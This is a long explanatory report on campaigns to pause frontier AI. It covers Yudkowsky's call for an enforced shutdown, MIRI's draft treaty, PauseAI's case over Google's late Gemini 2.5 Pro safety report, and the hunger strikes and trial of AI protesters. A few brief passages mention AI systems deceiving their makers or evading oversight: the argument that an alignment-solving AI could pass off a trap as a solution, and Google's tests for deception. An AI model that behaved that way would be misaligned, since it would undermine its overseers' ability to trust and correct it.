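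Some readers called the article a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that all law and every effective treaty rest on force, that he had been honest about what his proposal could involve, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. Others objected that most treaties bind only the states that sign them. He conceded that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The UN Security Council condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter, which makes it an awkward precedent for an argument about lawful force.

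The proposal is also much harder to defend if disaster is less likely. If large training runs are almost certain to kill everyone, even a serious risk of nuclear war may be worth accepting to stop them. A government that put the odds of extinction at 5 per cent, and thought an airstrike would carry a similar risk of nuclear war, could reasonably refuse to launch one.

The argument about violence returned in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". It also reported that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky's book. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's own words were violent rhetoric that had helped lead to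 this moment. Shapira answered that the movement's leaders reject lawless violence and support force only as a last resort, when someone has egregiously violated an established government policy.

A post about a book is weak evidence that the book caused an attack. But a reader who expects everyone to die soon may care little whether an act is legal, so the case against private violence needs a further reason. Yudkowsky (2026) offered one in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, which publishes recorded readings of such essays, he argued that only a global treaty on the specialised hardware would change the overall course, and that stopping any single company, researcher or national data centre would not.

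### From an article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. MIRI nevertheless began to shift from technical research towards policy and public communication that year. In May 2025, two members of its technical governance team, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four possible futures and rated their dangers:

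| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. Their low rating for the risk of war under a halt assumes that few countries would defy it, because enforcing it against those countries could involve the strikes Yudkowsky had described. Barnett and Scher wanted governments to first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI on demand, and then use it. The halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

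The treaty came in two versions. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put one on their book's website, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a fuller one that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both control AI mainly through hardware, because chips are easier to find than software. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces.

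The agreement would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The ceiling is therefore less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took, whereas the pause letter would have let companies keep training at GPT-4's level. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power.

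Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored facility. MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. Nobody accuses university laboratories of gambling with human survival, so the rule makes sense as a way to contain a technology rather than to punish the companies that raced to build it. Abecassis likewise describes the agreement as a defensive coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

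The two versions differ over who would be in charge. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, a 15-member council decides most questions by majority. In the November version, the United States and China start as the only council members and must agree unanimously, even to approve a short-notice inspection. That rule, as MIRI summarises it, would seem to let either country block an inspection of itself, although each would also keep watch with its own intelligence services.

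The November agreement also puts more limits on force than the TIME article did. States would need credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would have to exhaust other measures, such as sanctions, before using force. They would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the activity stopped. The book's draft, however, presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so proof of an illegal training run could count as proof of intent.

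MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify.

### Reckless, but not unusually so

The call is addressed to states, but it mainly blames companies. The publisher's description of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) calls the race "reckless" and says that many technology chief executives "throw caution to the wind". *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?*, on the book's website, says that Yudkowsky and Soares told Altman and Elon Musk before the founding of OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive,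 against scaling up AI before he joined OpenAI, so if their account is right, all three men had been warned.

Their most damaging comparison is with bridges. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the site. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent, at least ten thousand times the engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a bridge with such odds of killing even one person would be "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice". Amodei's figure is a guess, not a calculation like the engineers', but they reply that having only guesses makes the situation worse.

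Yet they deny that the people in charge of AI are especially reckless. In their view, the executives are ordinary optimists who have grown used to terrible odds, and AI differs from other fields in how much harm failure would do. They also reject the idea of a hidden plan. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* compares AI companies with banks that still impose password rules even though the rules' author has apologised for them.

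Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives who speak of extinction do not believe it, or at least have never imagined it happening to their own families. This complicates the charge of recklessness, because recklessness has to be conscious. An executive who repeats the warnings without believing them may be guilty only of negligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do not pursue the point, and write that in the end it does not matter how the executives excuse themselves. It doesn't matter for a treaty, but it does for deciding how much blame the executives deserve.

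Yudkowsky and Soares are hardest on the race defence, the claim AI researchers now make that China will build superintelligence if they do not. They observe that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, and add that anyone who sincerely thought both outcomes terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, they write that a company that believes it has to race "should be begging world leaders" to end the race. A company could do that without giving up its place in the race, so competition is no excuse for staying silent.

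Yudkowsky had been gentler in 2023, when he wrote in TIME that many researchers expected a catastrophe but carried on because others would continue without them. He called this "a stupid state of affairs" and asked the rest of humanity to help the industry out of it. By that reasoning, governments share the fault once they understand the problem, because only they can make everyone stop at once.

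### Whether a careful company deserves credit

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless", including Anthropic, which has a reputation as one of the more careful developers. They accuse Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them, and of having vague plans, such as having AI help solve alignment. They object that an AI able to do so would also be able to deceive its makers, who could not tell a sound solution from a trap.

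Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. But he added that "none of this makes a difference" and that the law should treat all the companies the same.

The call to shut down all frontier training follows if nobody can build superintelligence safely. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals alone would run a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careful company would run a 20 per cent risk. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 30 per cent. If joining makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk to 60 per cent, the overall risk returns to 40 per cent. But if every builder's risk is close to 100 per cent, joining cannot help, however careful the company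 is. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *When AI Builds Itself* argued similarly in Anthropic's defence that a company with better safety methods can justify racing unless it thinks doom is nearly certain.

The claim that no one can build superintelligence safely therefore defeats the argument that a careful company should build it before a careless one does. It is a much weaker reply to the argument that one company's withdrawal would change nothing. Yudkowsky himself argues that shutting down a single company would not change the course of events, and it is hard to see why that would be true when someone else closes the company but false when it closes itself. *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggests that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might persuade others if it closed and announced that its product was too dangerous to build, whereas an attack on its offices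 would not.

Many reviewers reject the near-certainty of doom on which the call for a shutdown depends. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson (2026) complains that the book makes an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though they have an interest in the matter, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considers the argument open rather than refuted. Even the sympathetic *Book Review* would add "probably" before "dies". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

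The demand for evidence is fair, but it conflicts with the argument about first failures: if the first real test would kill everyone, nobody can produce its result beforehand. The case for a shutdown therefore can't be expected to include an actual catastrophe, but it has to rest on weaker systems and analogies. Reasoning from these can show that a danger is serious, but is much less able to show that it is nearly certain.

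Some critics who do not accept the forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone still blame the companies. The reviewer for *AI Ethics*, part of the University of Texas teaching project Ethics Unwrapped, could not judge whether the forecast was right, but agreed that psychological pressures were driving executives and researchers "recklessly forward". Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, but that pursuing it can do damage.

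A company can be reckless even if catastrophe is not nearly certain, and a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for civilisation is a substantial risk. But at those odds, which are Amodei's own estimate, a company's care might reduce the danger. A critic who relies on that estimate must therefore show either that Anthropic's part in the race does not lower the overall risk, or that the company had no right to take such a gamble on everyone else's behalf.

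## PauseAI's mock trial of Google DeepMind

On 30 June 2025, members of the protest group PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, where they accused the company of breaking written promises about safety testing. Anyone could check this charge by comparing the promises with what the company had published, without having to argue about the odds of disaster, as campaigners must when they accuse a company of gambling with everyone's lives.

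Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the pause letter, and put his job as head of a software firm on hold. The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has since grown into an international organisation with national groups such as PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller. It has rules on how members should speak about AI companies, and it has split with PauseAI US.

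PauseAI wants a halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It proposes an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety, and could release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The proposal is a moratorium, despite the group's name, because governments would have to impose it. No developer can currently guarantee safety, so the rule would stop frontier training until one could.

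On 13 May 2024, PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. Meindertsma said that the people attending the summit were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race". The summit produced voluntary promises by AI companies, which PauseAI used against Google a year later.

### The promises made in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

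The boldest promise is in paragraph IV. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and it undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies had therefore already promised to pause under conditions that each would largely define and judge for itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping that promise unless they know what its tests found and who ran them. PauseAI built its case on other paragraphs, which cover testing and disclosure. Those paragraphs contain many qualifications, no deadline for publishing test results and no penalties.

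Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list two similar promises that Google had made in 2023. At the White House that July, Google agreed to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing best, including any results on dangerous capabilities that it could responsibly disclose. In October it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar pledge.

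Governments already had reason to doubt such commitments. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

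### A model without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It called the model "experimental" and said that it beat rival systems on common tests "by meaningful margins". A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune also asked whether the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, or its American counterpart had tested the model. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

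Google published its first report, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card lists tests for dangerous capabilities among those Google had run but gives no results from them. Its only safety figures compare the model with an older one on five automated tests. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of breaking content rules in text was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and did not mention outside testers.

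Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, called the document "meager". He wrote on X that the gaps suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He added that Google might instead have finished its tests and been holding back the results until it released the model to all its users.

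Google published the missing results on 28 April, in an update that expanded the card to 17 pages. The results covered the model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, automate AI research, and deceive and evade oversight. Google uses "critical capability level" for the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level in any of the four areas, but it had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level. Google wrote in the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a model released in the next few months might reach that critical level, and that the company was speeding up its precautions.

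The public had therefore been using the model for almost five weeks before learning that it had triggered one of Google's own alerts. The update also mentioned "third party external testers" for the first time, but did not name them. Google said outsiders had tested the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it reported only its internal results in that area.

### The trial and the letter

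PauseAI had expected more than 100 people at the June protest, which it later called its biggest so far. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* describes a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in King's Cross. Ella Hughes, who organised it, said Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", however lax politicians had become.

The group made three demands, set out in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*:

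- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each model, it should say which government agencies and independent groups had tested it, and when.

None of these would have slowed the training of a model, which made them much easier to support than a moratorium. PauseAI UK's volunteers wrote to their members of parliament asking them to sign a letter containing all three. Sixty parliamentarians had signed when the group published the letter on 29 August, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

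The number of legislators who signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63, with 14 in the House of Commons, 22 in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They range from Greens to Conservatives, but most cannot vote in the Commons, where a British government would need a majority to regulate Google DeepMind. The letter does not ask for a pause, so their signatures are not evidence that they want one.

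Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed "real regulation". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans for regulation, partly to align with the Trump administration.

The letter also prompted Google to disclose to TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing the model to the public on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have affected the decision to release it.

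### Google's defence

Google gave its main explanation on 3 April, when Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them. The company had already run safety tests, she said, and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product.

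The company's later statements were broader. In April a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said the company would publish a full technical report "once per model family", after the final version came out. After the mock trial, the company told the Islington Tribune that it continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting as the technology changed. In August it told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

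The Seoul text supports some of PauseAI's charges much better than others.

| What Google promised | What it did | How well the charge holds up |
|---|---|---|
| To assess risks "before deploying" a model (paragraph I) | Said it had tested before release, but gave no results on dangerous capabilities for 34 days | Unproven, because late publication does not show late testing |
| To consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I) | Gave the UK institute the model only after release | Weak, because the wording leaves the choice largely to Google |
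| To "publicly report" capabilities and limitations | Published a thin report after 22 days and a fuller one after 34 | Late by any ordinary standard, but the text sets no deadline |
| To "explain how, if at all," outsiders help assess risks (paragraph VIII) | Mentioned no outside testers at first, then unnamed ones, then named four in August | Strong |

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII. The second charge is fair, at least for the first month. Because paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that uses no outside testers has to say so, and silence doesn't satisfy the promise. Google could reply that it had to explain how outsiders were involved, not who they were, and that its April update gave that explanation. But the paragraph lists governments as its first example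 of outsiders, and Google took five months to say whether any government had tested the model, even though reporters had asked.

The charge about the British institute is weaker than it looks. The commitments single out a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, although DeepMind is based in London. Still, Google's August statement described the institute's checks as "part of our development process", which is accurate only if development includes work done after release, because the checks came after hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

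Google labelled the model "experimental", but it had opened it to all its free users days before Doshi described a limited release, saying that it wanted to get it into "more people's hands asap". The Seoul text does not define deployment. If a company can decide for itself when a model counts as deployed, it can also decide when it must do the risk assessment it promised to complete beforehand. OpenAI similarly declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 that spring, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

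Google could have defended the late report without the label, because the companies had never agreed on a deadline. But a promise to report a model's capabilities and limits does little good if the company can publish the report after people have started relying on the model, and Google must have known that governments would expect the information around the time of release. A short delay is defensible, since a launch-day deadline might lead to rushed tests, but a company that wanted an extra month could have asked for it in Seoul.

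PauseAI overstated its case in places. It said on its protest page that Google had pledged "full transparency", although the companies had reserved the right to withhold sensitive commercial information and anything that would increase risk. It also linked the missing report, in the letter, to paragraph VIII, which concerns the role of outsiders and does not mention reports.

The most serious possibility is that Google released the model before finishing its tests for dangerous capabilities. In the May card, Google wrote that tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Its method assumes that if one model stays below the early-warning thresholds, models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. Google would have had little need to rely on the Gemini 2.0 tests if it had finished testing 2.5 before release.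 Google also wrote in the first card that its evaluations "were held prior to release", but the matching sentence in the May card lacks those words. The change may just be editing, and neither card gives the dates of the tests.

### From a late report to human extinction

The pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown both blamed companies for predicted harm, so the companies could dispute the prediction. PauseAI's case relied on the dates of Google's own documents, which Google could not dispute. The usual conditions for blame are easier to meet here because Google knew what it had promised and could have named its testers, as other developers did. Google did not plead the race defence. Competition may well explain why it released the model before a report was ready, but it would have been a poor excuse for withholding a list of names. PauseAI's three demands are the kind of procedural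 safeguard that Pi and colleagues advised campaigners to seek first.

The charge that Google broke a promise about disclosure is easy to prove, but breaking such a promise is wrong without being reckless in itself. Google's own tests, if they were sound, showed no severe danger, and PauseAI accepted that current models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction".

The group connected the late report to extinction mainly by arguing from precedent. On the PauseAI protest page, it asked what hope there is of holding companies to account when AI could threaten humanity's existence if they can ignore their commitments now, when the risks are fairly low. It added that progress is unpredictable, so developers need to test every generation of models to avoid being surprised by a sudden leap. In the letter, it noted that Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence might arrive within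 five years, and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10 per cent or more. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background paper for signatories, also quotes the 2023 extinction statement, which Hassabis had signed.

Some protesters outside the office warned of human extinction. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told the Islington Tribune that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die" was "an incredibly likely scenario". A late model card isn't evidence for that prediction, but it is evidence about whether to trust a company's word. The argument from precedent requires only the latter, because a company that neglects an easy promise gives outsiders less reason to expect it to keep a harder one.

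PauseAI could have made the connection more directly by citing paragraph IV, which none of its documents on the case quotes. In that paragraph, Google promised to stop if it could not keep a model's risks within limits. Unless Google reports its tests promptly and says who checked them, nobody outside the company can know whether that promise requires it to stop.

The choice of defendant also drew criticism, because other companies had done as badly or worse. Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a safety report for it in late August. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about the other cases too and had picked Google because it was nearby. Google is no less guilty for this, but the case can't show that it was unusually careless.

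### What Google changed afterwards

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card and safety results when it released the model in November 2025, as a reader of the blog thezvi pointed out in a comment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also described what outside testers had found. On chemical and biological weapons, for instance, they judged that the model might save trained users time but was of little help, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. The company wrote that it runs its early-warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which is close to PauseAI's view of when the duty to test should apply.

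The report still did not name the testers, who had worked on what Google called a similar earlier version of the model. Google's rivals did name theirs, according to a comparison published that month, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI listed nine outside groups for GPT-5, and Anthropic listed two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison also suggests that the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the May preview, which came after the version Google had released in March.

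On 11 December Google DeepMind announced a wider research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the groups that had tested the company's models, including Gemini 3. It did not give the dates of the tests or state whether the institute had received Gemini 3 before the public did. PauseAI had therefore got a prompt report and, after another wait, some names, but not the dates it had asked for. It is hard to say how much of this PauseAI brought about, because journalists had been pressing Google since April and a European Union code of practice called for its signatories to have independent experts evaluate their models.

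On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and other groups led more than 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). In its invitation to the march, *March Against the Machines*, PauseAI counted Hassabis as already won over because he had told the reporter Emily Chang that he would support a pause. PauseAI was asking for support conditional on every other developer stopping too, with independent auditors checking that they had. A chief executive risks little by giving that kind of support, since nobody can accuse him of breaking his word until all his rivals have stopped.

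## Hunger strikes and blockades at company offices

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis to try to get commitments from them. Members of the group Stop AI had already chained shut OpenAI's front door, and one of them went to court hoping to argue that the danger of AI had made it necessary to break the law. In February 2026, protesters marched past AI companies' London offices because they wanted chief executives to back a pause.

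### Fasting outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old from Florida, had put a 20-year career in the jewellery business on hold to warn people about AI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that in 2022 he had already fasted for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County over climate change, and then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

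On 2 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, living on water, electrolytes and vitamins. He gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei to stop developing advanced AI. He told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that he would continue until he got a meeting. He said in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that if Amodei was not willing to stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

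Amodei could have answered the demand to stop by arguing that rivals would gain if his company did, but an hour's conversation would not have helped any rival. Reichstadter said he was owed an explanation because of the risk to himself and his children, though everyone else on Earth could make the same claim. That is a good reason for Amodei to explain himself in public, as he has often done, but a weaker reason to meet anyone willing to starve for a meeting. Giving in to one hunger strike may also encourage the next.

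Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days, with no response from Amodei, because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). He had also wanted Amodei to acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence, which Amodei had already done in 2023 by signing the extinction statement.

Michaël Trazzi began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter started, and Denys Sheremet fasted there too. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. According to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*, he asked Hassabis for a more limited commitment, a public promise to release no new frontier models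 if rival companies promised the same. By 14 September, Trazzi had stopped after fainting, while Sheremet continued.

Like the conditional pause that PauseAI later wanted chief executives to support, this promise would have required little of Hassabis. It also covered only releases, not training, so a company could have kept it while continuing to build stronger models in private. Hassabis later said he would support a pause, but the fasts were probably not the reason.

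Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but a commenter on the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* suggested reasons for protesting there. Protesters had already got into trouble at OpenAI, and many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance might start arguments inside the company.

### Stop AI at OpenAI's door

Reichstadter is also one of the best-known activists in Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group. Its interim leader, Matthew Hall, told Levy (*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025) that the group wanted a "permanent global ban" on developing superintelligence. This goes further than the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement because the ban would remain however good safety research became.

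The group took inspiration from the climate movements Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and by October 2024 it was explaining online why it barricaded OpenAI, according to Techdirt, which is critical of the group. Its slogans include "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Police have arrested several members since 2024.

The blockade that led to a trial took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers cited them.

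Three people, including Reichstadter, faced charges over the protest. Stop AI's side served a subpoena on Altman while he was on stage at a public event, but a court quashed it in December 2025. In 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering for 40 years at City College of San Francisco, became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. She cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us" to explain why she had blocked the door.

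### What a necessity defence requires

Kaufmyn said that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard can use this defence by admitting the break-in but arguing that freezing to death would have been worse. Morally, she is justifying what she did, although courts often call necessity an excuse.

Defendants have a lot to gain from presenting a necessity defense to a jury. In 2019 five climate activists planted a vegetable garden on railway tracks in Portland, Oregon, to block the route to an oil company. They admitted this but argued necessity. The jury deadlocked, and prosecutors then dropped the charges, as Willamette Week reported in *Multnomah County Drops Charges Against Climate Activists Who Blocked Portland Railroad Tracks* (2020).

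The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), requires a defendant claiming necessity to prove that each of six conditions was more likely than not met. A judge can refuse to give the instruction if the defendant lacks substantial evidence for any one of them.

First, the defendant must have acted in an emergency. The hiker can point to the snow, but a protester at OpenAI in February 2025 could not show that superintelligence was about to arrive. She might reply that the emergency is the approaching last chance to act, even if the danger itself is further off. That is a reasonable moral argument, but the California Court of Appeal took a stricter view in an animal rights case a few weeks before the Kaufmyn verdict.

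Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of Direct Action Everywhere, joined a mass entry to an egg farm and supported a similar action at a duck farm. In the Animal Legal & Historical Center's copy of *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the court accepts that preventing cruelty to animals is public policy in California. But the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, which undermined the claim that they were responding to an emergency. By the same reasoning, protesters who bring a chain and padlock to an office will struggle to show that they had no time to try alternatives.

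Second, the defendant must have had no adequate legal alternative. The police had offered the protesters a legal alternative a few feet away. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens, which helps a defendant a little because it suggests a lawsuit was not an adequate alternative. She would still have to explain why petitions, lawful protests and meetings with legislators were inadequate, when the evidence might show only that they had not worked yet.

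Proportion is much easier to establish. The defendant must not have created a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid, and a locked office door is a far smaller danger than human extinction. A prosecutor could argue that a chained entrance is dangerous in a fire, but that would hardly change the comparison.

The federal version, the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, explicitly requires that the defendant reasonably expected her conduct to prevent the harm, which California's wording only implies. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to stay alive can meet this test. But blocking OpenAI's front door on a Saturday does not stop computers in distant data centres from training a model, and it has even less effect on Google or Anthropic. Protesters can answer that a blockade works indirectly, by alerting the public and pushing governments to act, but that weakens their claim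 that they had no lawful alternative, because legal protest works in the same way.

The defendant must also have actually believed that the act was necessary, and that belief must have been reasonable. Evidence about AI risk would help most with this requirement, which is why Kaufmyn wanted Altman to testify. Her fear looks more reasonable if the company's chief executive has expressed it too. But even if Altman testified that AI might kill everyone, that would not show that blocking the company's doors could prevent it.

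Courts may be reluctant to hear such evidence at all. In April 2026, a federal judge in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI barred an expert witness from discussing extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The ruling did not bind criminal courts, but it shows that a judge may regard testimony about extinction as a distraction from the dispute.

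Finally, the defendant must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Kaufmyn had no difficulty with this requirement, but a frontier developer that used the race defence to plead necessity would, because each company in the race helps create the pressure that it says leaves it no choice.

A protester could satisfy all six conditions and still lose on grounds of public policy. California courts have denied the defence to people who demonstrated illegally outside an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. They also denied it to a woman who hoarded cats to save them from being put down, because state law allowed the cats to be put down. No law forbids companies from training frontier models, so a judge could conclude that the protesters were asking a jury to impose a ban that legislators had not imposed.

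### The conviction and the jail term

The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported the same convictions. The announcement did not include the outcomes for the other two defendants.

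The Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026) that the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. This could mean that the jury considered a necessity defence and rejected it, or that the judge never allowed them to consider one. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what the jurors thought about the danger of AI.

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. She began her term on 14 August and expected to serve seven days. Kaufmyn, 69, is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

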